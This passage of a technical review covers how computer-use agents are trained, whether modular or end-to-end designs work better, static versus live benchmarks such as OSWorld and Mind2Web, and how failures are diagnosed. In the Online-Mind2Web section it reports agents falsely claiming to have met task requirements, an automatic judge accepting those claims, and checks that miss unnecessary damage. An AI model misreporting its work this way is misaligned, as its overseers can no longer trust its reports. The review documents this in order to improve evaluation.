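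Training on written reasoning can improve a model even when that reasoning is a poor record of how the actions were chosen. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small models from Apple, returns to the method that Qin and colleagues distrusted. For phone tasks, Gao and colleagues gave a stronger model the correct action and had it write a thought to go with it. They found the richer thoughts vital for training a capable agent. Better performance therefore doesn't prove that the thoughts an agent prints cause its actions.

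OpenCUA, an open project that Xinyuan Wang, Bowen Wang and colleagues released in 2025, collected demonstrations on a larger scale. People recorded more than 22,000 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. A model then compared the screens before and after each action, marked mistaken steps so that training would skip them, and wrote reasoning that included reflection on what had just happened. OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld.

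### Learning to recover from mistakes

A demonstration without mistakes doesn't show an agent what to do after a wrong click. Qin and colleagues had UI-TARS attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual computers, filtered the results, and asked annotators to find the errors. For each error, an annotator wrote the action the agent should have taken and the best next action after the mistake. For example, if the agent had closed a web page it needed to bookmark, the next action was to reopen the page.

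Each correction gives a pair, a mistaken action a and a better action a′ in the same situation s. Qin and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log π(a′|s)/π₀(a′|s) − log π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when π raises the probability of the better action relative to the mistaken one, compared with π₀. The constant β controls how far π may move from π₀.

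Before this stage, UI-TARS-72B scored 18.7% on OSWorld with 15 steps and 18.8% with 50, so the extra steps barely helped. Afterwards, it scored 22.7% with 15 steps and 24.6% with 50. This fits the idea that an agent needs to know how to recover from mistakes before extra steps help much, although they still added only 1.9 points.

### Reinforcement learning in running environments

DPO on stored corrections still doesn't reward a model for finishing a task. Reinforcement learning in a running environment does, because the model acts, the software changes, and a check at the end decides the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* gives a mathematical reason for going beyond imitation. If an imitating agent errs with probability ε at each of H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to Hε, but the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H²ε. With ε at 1% and 50 steps,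 Hε is 0.5 and H²ε is 25. The loss can grow faster because one wrong click can take the agent to a screen that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to err again.

The UI-TARS line moved in this direction within months. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning over whole multi-step tasks in sandboxes, isolated computers where mistakes do no harm. A "data flywheel" feeds the model's output back into later training. The developers trained separate agents for different specialities, then blended their parameters into a single model. That model scored 68.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in software projects, which the developers take as a sign that the training method works beyond graphical interfaces.

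MintAct shows the usual order of training in more detail. Its models first learned grounding and single steps from still screenshots, then whole trajectories at a lower resolution. Gao and colleagues then trained a separate specialist for each domain (phones, desktops, the web and tool use), used the specialists' successful runs to train one model, and finished with reinforcement learning across all four domains. They could run more than 200 desktops at once. For the desktop stage, they chose about 3,000 tasks, preferring those on which the model succeeded about half the time, so that its attempts would differ in reward. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.9% on OSWorld-Verified.

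This sort of practice is difficult on real computers because websites change, a sent email can't be unsent, and developers often can't inspect the database that would show whether an order went through. *Fara-1.5* (2026) therefore uses websites that a coding agent built. The developers control the pages, the database and the initial data, so they can check the stored result directly, even for tasks that need a login or take an irreversible action. They found that the diversity of environments mattered more than the volume of data. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole applications in twelve categories, with automatic testing and repair, partly to stop agents from overfitting to a few familiar programs.

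### A synthetic computer with a past

The most elaborate of these efforts, WildAWM, creates entire personal computers (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent World Model in the Wild*). It begins by inventing a person with an occupation, contacts and things to do. A coding agent plans that person's activities one day at a time and writes a program to add the resulting messages, orders and files to the computer. The system keeps a day only if two separate runs of the program produce the same state. By the last day, a typical computer holds about 50 local files and 171,600 database records.

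One task involves an audio-visual technician fitting out a sports bar. The agent has to find the client's approval in a chat, write a script that compares an inventory, a list of materials and a specification sheet, and put the best surge protector in a shopping basket. Two products have identical specifications, and only the photographs show which one has the white body and digital display that the user asked for. The agent therefore has to interpret images as part of its reasoning, halfway through the plan. It then writes a note and messages a colleague.

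Each task comes with a list of N checks on the final state. In simplified form, the reward is

r = min{1, V + (0.1/N) Σ vᵢ}

where vᵢ is 1 if check i passes and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 only if every check passes. An attempt that passes three of four checks therefore earns 0.075, and a complete success earns 1. The small partial reward helps when every attempt fails, because the model can still learn from the difference between passing three checks and passing one. An attempt that ends in an invalid command earns −1.

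Models generated the tasks and the automatic checks as well as the computers, so a task or its checks could be faulty. The system has varied agents attempt each task six times, three of those times with hints. It keeps a task only if at least one attempt succeeds and the task is not too easy. The checks must also agree with two model-based judges on all six attempts, and must fail on the untouched computer. Finally, the system tells one judge that its verdict on an attempt was wrong, asks it to investigate again, and rejects the task if the judge changes its verdict. This process left 341 tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solves about 60%.

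Wang and colleagues tested these filters by removing one at a time and training a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting demonstrations. With all the filters, the model averaged 31.9% across four benchmarks, up from 22.3% before training. Without the filter requiring checks and judges to agree, it averaged 22.6%, almost no improvement. On OSWorld-Verified, however, the model did slightly worse after training on the fully filtered data than before training.

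The main result came from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which first imitated 100 demonstrations and then practised on 208 tasks by reinforcement learning. Its average on eight outside benchmarks rose from 42.8% to 53.4%, and its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 33.2% to 49.2%. Skipping the demonstrations lowered the average to 48.1%, a larger drop than any other change to the training recipe caused. The 4-billion-parameter model also improved on average, but it only went from 0.9% to 1.0% on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks. Practice on synthetic computers evidently transfers, but it couldn't overcome the limits of a very small model. The agents could also use command lines and tools, so the gains don't measure clicking alone.

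### The case for separate modules

A developer can replace one module without changing the others. In *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) paired one planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five models to carry out its instructions on 39 OSWorld tasks. The success rate ranged from 10.3% to 43.6%, depending on which model carried out the instructions. The team's own LAMO-3B reached 38.5%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a larger model trained to do whole tasks by itself, reached 28.2%. This suggests that a good end-to-end agent isn't necessarily a good component.

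Specialist models can also be small. In Agent S2, 7-billion-parameter grounding models gave better results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same role. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *GAIR* that training a general model heavily on interfaces may make it lose some of what it learned before, so it may be wiser to leave the general model unchanged and pair it with specialists.

Modular systems are also easier to inspect than end-to-end models. The manager's list of subgoals is the worker's input, so a person who reads "Export the sheet" knows what the worker was asked to do. An end-to-end model also writes out its reasoning before it acts, but the reader has less assurance that the action depended on that reasoning. Even with a readable list, the worker may misinterpret a subgoal and do something else.

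### The case against

Each handover between modules leaves out some information. Agent S2's visual expert receives a screenshot and a phrase, but not the user's request. If the phrase is "the Save button" and two windows each have one, the expert can't use the task's purpose to choose between them. LAMO's executor likewise receives the screen and one instruction, but not the overall goal. In the surge-protector task, a planner working from a written description of the shop page would succeed only if the description happened to include each product's colour.

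There are also errors that no module can correct. GAIR runs several specialist models on a screenshot and has a general model weigh their answers. The general model made the correct decision 87.0% of the time when two specialists were right, but only 56.8% of the time when one was. The system often had the right answer and rejected it, because the general model couldn't reliably identify which specialist was correct. Wei and colleagues tested this only on finding elements in still images, where a wrong choice can't cause errors in later steps.

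The third objection concerns learning. When Agent S2 fails because the worker described a button badly, nothing in the system trains the worker's model to write better descriptions for that grounder. Training an end-to-end model can adjust everything that contributed to the failure. But this limitation comes from assembling a system out of finished commercial models, not from using modules. LAMO-3B's developers trained its several roles together, with one shared set of parameters.

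MintAct weakens the argument that specialists must remain separate, because the jointly trained model matched or beat models of the same size trained on only one domain. But Gao and colleagues compared domains such as phones and desktops, not abilities such as planning and grounding, so the experiment doesn't directly test the division in Agent S2.

### Matched comparisons and the current leader

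A fair test would use the same underlying model with and without the modules. LAMO comes closest to this. Wang and colleagues ran LAMO-3B on MiniWoB++, a collection of simple web tasks, first as a single end-to-end agent and then as four copies with separate roles. One copy described the screen, another planned, a third chose the next action and a fourth carried it out.

| Arrangement | Success on MiniWoB++ |
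|---|---|
| LAMO-3B alone | 50.0% |
| LAMO-3B in four roles | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro planning, LAMO-3B acting | 77.2% |

The first two rows use identical parameters, so the 10.9-point gain can't come from better specialists. But the four-role version made several model calls per action, and LAMO's training had prepared it for those roles. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, which a single model could also use by thinking longer. The last two rows show that a small executor can help a much stronger planner. The effect was greater on AndroidWorld, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.0% alone and 60.3% with LAMO-3B.

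Agent S2 offers a looser comparison. On OSWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.0% with Anthropic's own computer-use tool, UI-TARS-72B scored 24.6%, and Agent S2, which combined the two models, scored 34.5%. Agent S2 also had a store of past experience and information from the web, so the division of labour accounts for only part of the difference. Together, these results are good evidence that modules helped the models of 2024 and 2025, especially those that were bad at pointing.

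By late 2026, one strong general model in a harness is the leading design. Wang and colleagues ran the frontier models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, with one model both deciding and acting. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.6% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.3%. These models are better than their predecessors in almost every way, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the design. But the original reason for a separate grounder has mostly gone, because Astra can find most small targets without help.

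The developers of Agent S2 also moved towards a simpler design. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues dropped the manager and used a single policy that could revise its plan at any step. Separate modules remain attractive where cost matters, for example when a small model runs on a phone and calls a larger one for difficult decisions.

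### An older dispute in robotics

Roboticists argued over a similar division forty years ago. Many mobile robots then worked in a fixed sequence, often called sense-plan-act. Sensors supplied data, one program built a model of the room, another planned a route through it, and the motors followed the route. Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a different division in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). His lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but each layer ran from sensors to motors, so the robot could still avoid obstacles if the exploring layer failed.

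Brooks gave the general argument in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He wrote that AI researchers had made planning look easy by giving their programs a few tidy facts about the world. The hard part was picking those facts out of a real scene, and the researchers had done that themselves. He also doubted that a module would fit into a complete system if its developers could choose both its inputs and its outputs. He wanted researchers to build simple but complete robots, test them in ordinary surroundings, and have them sense the world directly instead of keeping a detailed internal model of it.

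David Kirsh replied the same year in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* He accepted that a creature could do a surprising amount by reacting to what it senses, but argued that this approach stops working when behaviour depends on things the creature can't currently sense, such as a future danger or another agent's intentions. In those cases it needs concepts, which let it represent what is absent and apply what it knows to new situations.

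Brooks's warning about modules applies directly to software agents. The designers of a grounding test do the planner's work in advance, much as the earlier researchers had handled perception for the robot. Software agents also consult the world, as Brooks advised, when they take a new screenshot at each cycle and, in Agent S2's case, replan from the current screen.

Other parts of Brooks's argument apply poorly to computer use. A robot has to keep its balance and avoid collisions while it thinks, but a spreadsheet usually stays the same while an agent decides what to do. Much of a computer's state is also off screen, including the second sheet and the old PDF, so Kirsh's objection is especially strong here. Brooks expected reasoning to be fairly simple once a creature could perceive and move well, but general models developed in a different order. GPT-4o could discuss a program's menus when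 it could hardly click on them.

The success of end-to-end models does not show that he was right about representation either. UI-TARS has no separate planner, but it writes down subgoals, carries them from step to step and draws on millions of tutorials. Combining reasoning and planning in one model removes the boundary between modules, but the model still uses plans and representations.

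## From recorded screenshots to tasks in a running operating system

Between 2023 and 2024, tests of computer-use agents moved from recordings to running software, much as Brooks had recommended for robots. A static test shows the agent one recorded screen at a time and compares its answer with a stored action. A live test gives the agent a task in running software, lets it act freely, and then checks the final state of the computer. The two methods can give very different scores for the same agent, mainly because only a live test makes the agent deal with its own mistakes.

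### One recorded step at a time

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Crowd workers thought up the tasks and carried them out in a browser while a tool saved every page. Tasks took 7.3 actions on average. Each stored action pairs a page element with an operation, which is a click, typing or a choice from a list.

To test an agent, researchers give it the task, one saved page and the correct actions up to that point. The agent names the next element and operation, and the step counts as a success only if both match the recording. The test then moves on to the next saved page, whatever the agent answered. A whole task counts as a success only if every step does.

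On websites that had appeared in its training data, the best agent in the original paper got 52.0% of steps right but completed only 5.2% of tasks. A smaller version got 50.3% of steps right and completed 7.1% of tasks.

AndroidControl applies the same method to phones. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, gathered 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps. Before each action, the demonstrator typed a short instruction for it, such as "set the hours to 6" in a task about adding an alarm. Researchers can therefore test an agent with the overall goal alone, or with the goal and the instruction for the next step. The best model chose the right action 71.5% of the time with the goal alone and 86.6% with the instruction as well. The 15-point gap gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to decide on a step than to carry it out, two abilities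 that a live test can't easily separate.

Static tests are also easy to run and repeatable, and researchers still use them. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) scores agents on AndroidControl with simple rules: a click must land inside the target's box, typed text must match the stored text, and a scroll must go in the stored direction.

### What a stored action leaves out

Suppose someone records the budget task from the first section and turns the recording into a static test. The table shows how an agent might score on four of its steps.

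| Stored action | Agent's action | Score | Next screen in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on B4 | Click on B5 | Wrong | B4 is selected |
| Type 1,250 and press Enter | Type 1,250 and press Enter | Right | B4 shows 1,250 |
| Open the File menu | Click on the PDF button in the toolbar | Wrong | The File menu is open |
| Choose the PDF export | Choose the PDF export | Right | A window asks for a file name |

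The agent scores 50% on steps and fails the task. One of its two "errors" is a valid shortcut, since the toolbar button also produces a PDF. The other is a real mistake, but the next recorded screen shows B4 selected, as if the first click had been correct. In a running spreadsheet, the agent would have typed the March rent into the row for April, and it would have had to notice this and put the old figure back.

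Static tests penalise valid actions in practice. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that lost marks on Mind2Web for choosing an element nested inside the recorded one, although both did the same thing. The agent also lost marks for clicking on a text box before typing, because the recorded action was to type straight away. *MobiBench* (2025) estimates that phone tasks have an average of 2.95 valid actions per step.

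Some newer static tests accept more than one answer. The test in *OpenCUA* (2025) stores several acceptable actions for a step. *ElderBench* (2026) records several people doing the same task and merges their routes into a graph, so the agent may switch from one person's route to another's. This removes some of the unfairness, but an agent still fails if it finds a route that nobody recorded.

Scoring an agent step by step on recorded screenshots can overstate its ability, because the test puts it back on the correct screen after every error. Scoring whole tasks on recordings tends to understate it, because a single unusual choice counts as failure. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats the whole-task score as a lower bound on live success, and cites an agent that scored 12% on recordings and 36% online.

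### Free action and a check at the end

OSWorld's 369 tasks run in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. A configuration file for each task specifies the saved state to restore, the files to copy in and the programs to open. Xie and colleagues often start a task partway through, with documents open and windows already arranged, because people tend to ask for help at that point. The agent can then use the mouse and keyboard freely until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

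A script then inspects the result. One function retrieves the relevant evidence, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and another compares it with what the task requires. The benchmark has 134 of these comparison functions, and writing and checking the evaluation took about two hours per task. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that the program doesn't have. The agent gets credit for those only if it reports that they can't be done.

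For the budget task, a script could open the saved spreadsheet, check that B4 contains 1,250, and look for a PDF with the new figure. The agent would get the same score whether it used the File menu or the toolbar button. The stray click on B5 would do no harm if the agent restored the April rent. If it didn't, a script that checked only B4 and the PDF would still pass it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do little to detect unnecessary damage, and later audits found that such scripts had scored some attempts wrongly.

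WebArena applies the same idea to the web, with 812 tasks on simulated sites. AndroidWorld applies it to phones and, according to *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), judges completion from the final state of the interface. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which extends OSWorld's framework to Windows, describes OSWorld and AndroidWorld as the first benchmarks to test agents in real operating systems, on computers and phones respectively.

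### How small errors add up

Live tasks are unforgiving if every step has to go right. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then

pⁿ

An agent with 95% accuracy per step completes about 60% of 10-step tasks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and about 21% of 30-step tasks (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Li and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect". They calculate that an agent needs 99% accuracy per step to complete 95% of five-step tasks. Completing 95% of 30-step tasks would require about 99.8%.

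Real agents' errors aren't independent from step to step. With 52.0% accuracy per step and 7.3 steps, the formula predicts that Mind2Web's best agent would complete about 0.8% of tasks, but it completed 5.2%. Errors cluster in harder tasks, leaving some easier ones free of errors, and short tasks also raise the average completion rate.

The assumption that one failure ruins the task matters more for live tests. Let r be the probability that the agent notices an error and repairs it. A step then ends badly only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, so the probability of completing the task becomes

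[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

The table keeps p at 95% and changes only r.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Success over 10 steps | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 78% | 47% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% |

An agent that repairs four in five of its errors effectively raises its accuracy per step from 95% to 99%. Two agents with identical scores on a static test could therefore complete 21% and 74% of the same 30-step tasks if only the second repairs its errors. The formula is still too simple, because repairs take extra steps and can themselves go wrong. The agent can retype the April rent if it remembers the figure, but some errors, such as sending an email by mistake, can't be undone.

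Recovering from a mistake is a separate skill from clicking correctly the first time. After typing into B5, the agent has to look at the sheet, see that the result differs from what it expected, work out that it clicked one row too low, and correct the mistake. This requires perception, reasoning and planning together. A static test never requires recovery because it supplies the correct history and the correct next screen.

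Results at different step limits fit this account. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists several models that attempted the tasks with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
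| UI-TARS-72B | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 added 20 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and only 3 to UI-TARS-72B's. Recovery from mistakes is probably part of the reason, as the previous section suggested for UI-TARS, but these figures don't isolate its effect. Some tasks need more than 15 steps even without a mistake, and an agent that works in smaller steps will also benefit more from a higher limit.

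### The same agents on recordings and on real devices

*DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of static and live scores. It scored the same agents both ways on 309 goals in 37 Android apps. The static score came from comparing each action with a human demonstration of the goal. For the live score, a person prepared the app, let the agent work, stopped it if it tried something unsafe, and judged whether it had reached the goal.

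| Agent | Correct steps on recordings | Goals completed live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Meta's 1-billion-parameter model | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| Meta's 3-billion-parameter model | 70.7% | 44.3% |
| Meta's 8-billion-parameter model | 70.7% | 42.1% |
| The same 8-billion-parameter model, trained to write out its reasoning | 72.8% | 47.3% |

Every live score is lower than the matching static score, by 10 to 33 points. The ranking also changes, with Qwen2.5-VL 18 points behind Meta's smallest model on recorded steps but 4 points ahead of it on live goals. A likely reason is that Sun and colleagues trained their own models on demonstrations collected in the same way as the test recordings. Those models would have learned which of several valid actions a demonstrator tends to choose, which helps far more on a static test than on a live one.

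Meta's 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models had the same static score but differed by 2.2 points in live evaluation. That gap is small, but it is larger than the variation of about 0.4 points across three repeated live evaluations of the 3-billion-parameter model. Human experts completed 90.1% of the goals.

The compounding formula pⁿ predicts task completion poorly when p is static accuracy per step. Goals in the DigiData training set take about nine steps. If the test goals are similar, the formula predicts that Meta's smallest model, with 67.6% accuracy per step, would complete about 3% of them, but it completed 35.0%. Some of the steps scored as wrong must have been valid alternatives, and the model may have recovered from others. The data don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

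Some evidence also favours static tests. *OpenCUA* compared scores on its own static test of 100 tasks with live success within 15 steps, and found that they rose together along a power law, which is the general shape that pⁿ would produce. It used a low step limit for this comparison because agents with more steps can correct earlier errors. *UItron* (2025) gives a similar reason for the difference between its static and live results. One failed step on a recording fails the whole task, but a live agent can explore and recover. A static test with several acceptable answers is therefore a reasonable guide to how agents will rank on short live tasks, but probably a worse one as the step limit rises.

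### Moving Mind2Web to live websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a successor to Mind2Web that uses live websites. They first checked 650 of the original tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had out-of-date recordings, because the websites had changed. The new test has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Three-quarters of the tasks came from Mind2Web or its offshoot Mind2Web-Live, some rewritten, and 75 were new. Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

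| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 with Anthropic's computer-use tool | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 with Anthropic's computer-use tool | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Three newer agents had failed to improve on SeeAct, which dated from early 2024. This was surprising because developers had recently reported success rates close to 90% on another test, WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the "illusion" in the paper's title didn't come from static scoring.

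Xue and colleagues found problems with both WebVoyager's tasks and its judging. The benchmark covers only 15 websites, and many of its tasks have shortcuts. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to accept an agent's false report that it had met the requirements. A live test can therefore be as misleading as a static one if its tasks are too easy or its judge accepts false reports of success.

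Longer tasks were much harder. Average success was 31.6 points lower on tasks that took a person six to ten steps than on tasks that took up to five, and another 15.4 points lower on tasks of eleven steps or more. Compounding errors would produce a decline like this, but longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

Operator's lead seems to come partly from its ability to recover from mistakes. It often rechecked the task's requirements and corrected filters it had missed or set wrongly. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. Most other agents took about as many as a person when they succeeded, but they tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. A high step count doesn't always indicate recovery, though. Several agents, including Operator, took nearly twice as many steps when they failed as when they succeeded, largely because they repeated actions or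 ran into pop-up windows.

Later runs suggest that the harness also affected scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best result on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% in the Browser Use harness, 18 points lower than Xue and colleagues had measured with Anthropic's own tool. The two teams tested at different times on websites that keep changing, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

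### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

When Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in 2024, people completed 72.36% of its tasks. The best model, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%. No model given only screenshots completed more than 5.8% of them.

On 28 July 2025, Xie and colleagues replaced the benchmark with OSWorld-Verified. They corrected tasks that users had reported as faulty and reran the leading agents under uniform conditions. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and sometimes fail to load, so developers may leave them out and report results on the other 361. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

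The official results separate single models from what Xie and colleagues call agentic frameworks, which use one or more models in a structured workflow, often with a planner and a grounder. The table gives the best verified result of each kind at six points.

| Date | Best single model | Score | Best multi-part system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (original OSWorld) | GPT-4 | 12.2% | None listed | – |
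| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 56.0% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

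Agent S3 was the first system to pass the human score, in December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. With one attempt per task, it scored 66.0% using Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowly missed the human score in March 2026, with 72.1%. Single models passed it in April, when Holo3 reached 80.4% and Kimi K2.6 reached 73.1%.

In the version of the table Yutori updated on 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads the single models with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4%. That version predates GPT-6 Astra. Most entries come from a single run, so small gaps mean little. Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, almost as large as the 2.6-point gap between the two Claude models.

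Multi-part systems still lead overall, but it's unclear how much of their lead comes from dividing the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside a framework called Pointer Agent. But Pointer Agent could also act through code, which the single-model category excludes and which makes some OSWorld tasks easier. A single model's score also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% in the official test and 74.6% in the open-source harness described in the previous section.

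### What it means to pass the human score

The 72.36% comes from computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or the programs before. They attempted every task, and the median time was just under two minutes. They completed 84.9% of the tasks that took less than a minute and 49.6% of those that took more than three minutes. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of a sample of 100 WebArena tasks.

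An agent that scores above 72.36% therefore completes more of these short tasks than a capable newcomer. Someone who works in LibreOffice every day would probably beat the newcomer too. Sun and colleagues' experts completed 90.1% of their phone goals, which shows that trained people can score far above 72%, though on different tasks. The human figure also predates the July 2025 repair, so if faulty tasks caused some of the students' failures, people would do better on OSWorld-Verified.

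A higher average also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything the students could. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that agents did relatively well on tasks that a command could solve, such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds. People did better on visual editing, such as removing the highlighting from a document. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same research group, argues that high scores on the original tasks overstate progress because the tasks are too short and narrow.

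Agents also rank differently when users choose the tasks. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people set their own tasks for two anonymous agents, watch both work and pick the better one. They gathered 2,201 valid votes on 12 agents. CoAct-1, which can write code, had scored 59.9% on OSWorld-Verified, far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.6%. On users' own tasks, the judges rated 52.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts correct and only 41.8% of CoAct-1's. CoAct-1's figure is less certain because it had just 110 votes. However, Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or used it badly on unfamiliar requests. They also found that users preferred agents that corrected their own mistakes, even when the agents completed a similar share of the work.

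## Which part fails: using the division to diagnose errors

Developers should train a better grounder if their agent fails mostly because its clicks miss, but this will help very little if it fails mostly because its plans are bad. A live test doesn't show which is true, because it checks only the computer's final state. Researchers therefore go back to the failed attempts. Some read the trajectories and label each error, or have a model do so. Others use oracle substitution, in which they replace the output of one part of the agent with correct answers and count how many failures disappear.

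### Reading a failure and rerunning it

Suppose the agent in the budget task clicks on B5 instead of B4, types the new rent into the wrong row, doesn't notice, and exports the PDF. One reader might call this a grounding error, because the click came first. Another might call it a failure to check, because looking at the sheet would have let the agent fix the mistake. *CUADebug* (2026) resolves such cases by having its labelling model work backwards from the last step to the earliest one that introduced a new mistake, which here is the click.

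However, the earliest mistake isn't always the cause of a failure. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had trouble opening some documents near the start. An existing dataset listed this as the cause of the failure, although the agent had recovered and failed later for a different reason.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026), which studies teams of language-model agents, gives a stricter definition based on substitution. Take a failed trajectory, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with the ideal one, and let the agent continue from there. Let K be the set of steps at which this single correction turns failure into success. The decisive failure is then

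t* = min K

In the budget example, K contains the click on B5. It also contains the export, if the ideal action at that point was to go back and fix the sheet. The click is decisive because it is earlier, but correcting either step would have been enough. If the agent made two unrelated mistakes and each ruined the task by itself, K may be empty, in which case no single step is decisive.

Applying this definition properly means restoring the computer to its state at step t and running the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises several diagnostic methods for having a model reason about what would have happened instead of rerunning the agent. It argues that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

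Even a rerun can mislead, because agents sample their actions and may succeed the second time by luck. A fair test would repeat the run several times with and without the correction:

effect = P(success | step corrected) − P(success | step unchanged)

If the agent completes the task in eight of ten corrected runs and three of ten uncorrected ones, the correction raises its success rate by about 50 percentage points.

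### SeeAct with human help

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest early use of oracle substitution. Its agent, SeeAct, has GPT-4V look at a web page and describe the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A separate step then matches the description to an element in the page's code.

They tried three automatic ways to match GPT-4V's description to an element on the page. GPT-4V could give the element's text and type for a program to search for, choose from a written list of candidates, or choose among numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. In the oracle version, a person read GPT-4V's description and picked the element it described. The table gives the share of correct steps on recorded pages from Mind2Web, with 30 tasks in each column.

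| How SeeAct finds the element | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and type of the element | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Written list of candidates | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Human grounding scored 20 to 32 points higher than the best automatic method. Zheng and colleagues also examined 100 steps on which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong numbered box. In 54 of them, it invented a box or label for an element that had none. In the rest, it identified the element but connected it to the wrong number.

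The effect was smaller on live websites. SeeAct completed 34 of 90 tasks (37.8%) with the written list and 46 (51.1%) with human grounding. The gap was wider on longer tasks, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to grounding errors carrying over into later steps.

Better grounding clearly helped, which supports the paper's title. But even with perfect grounding, where a person did all the pointing, 44 of the 90 tasks failed, only about a fifth fewer failures than before.

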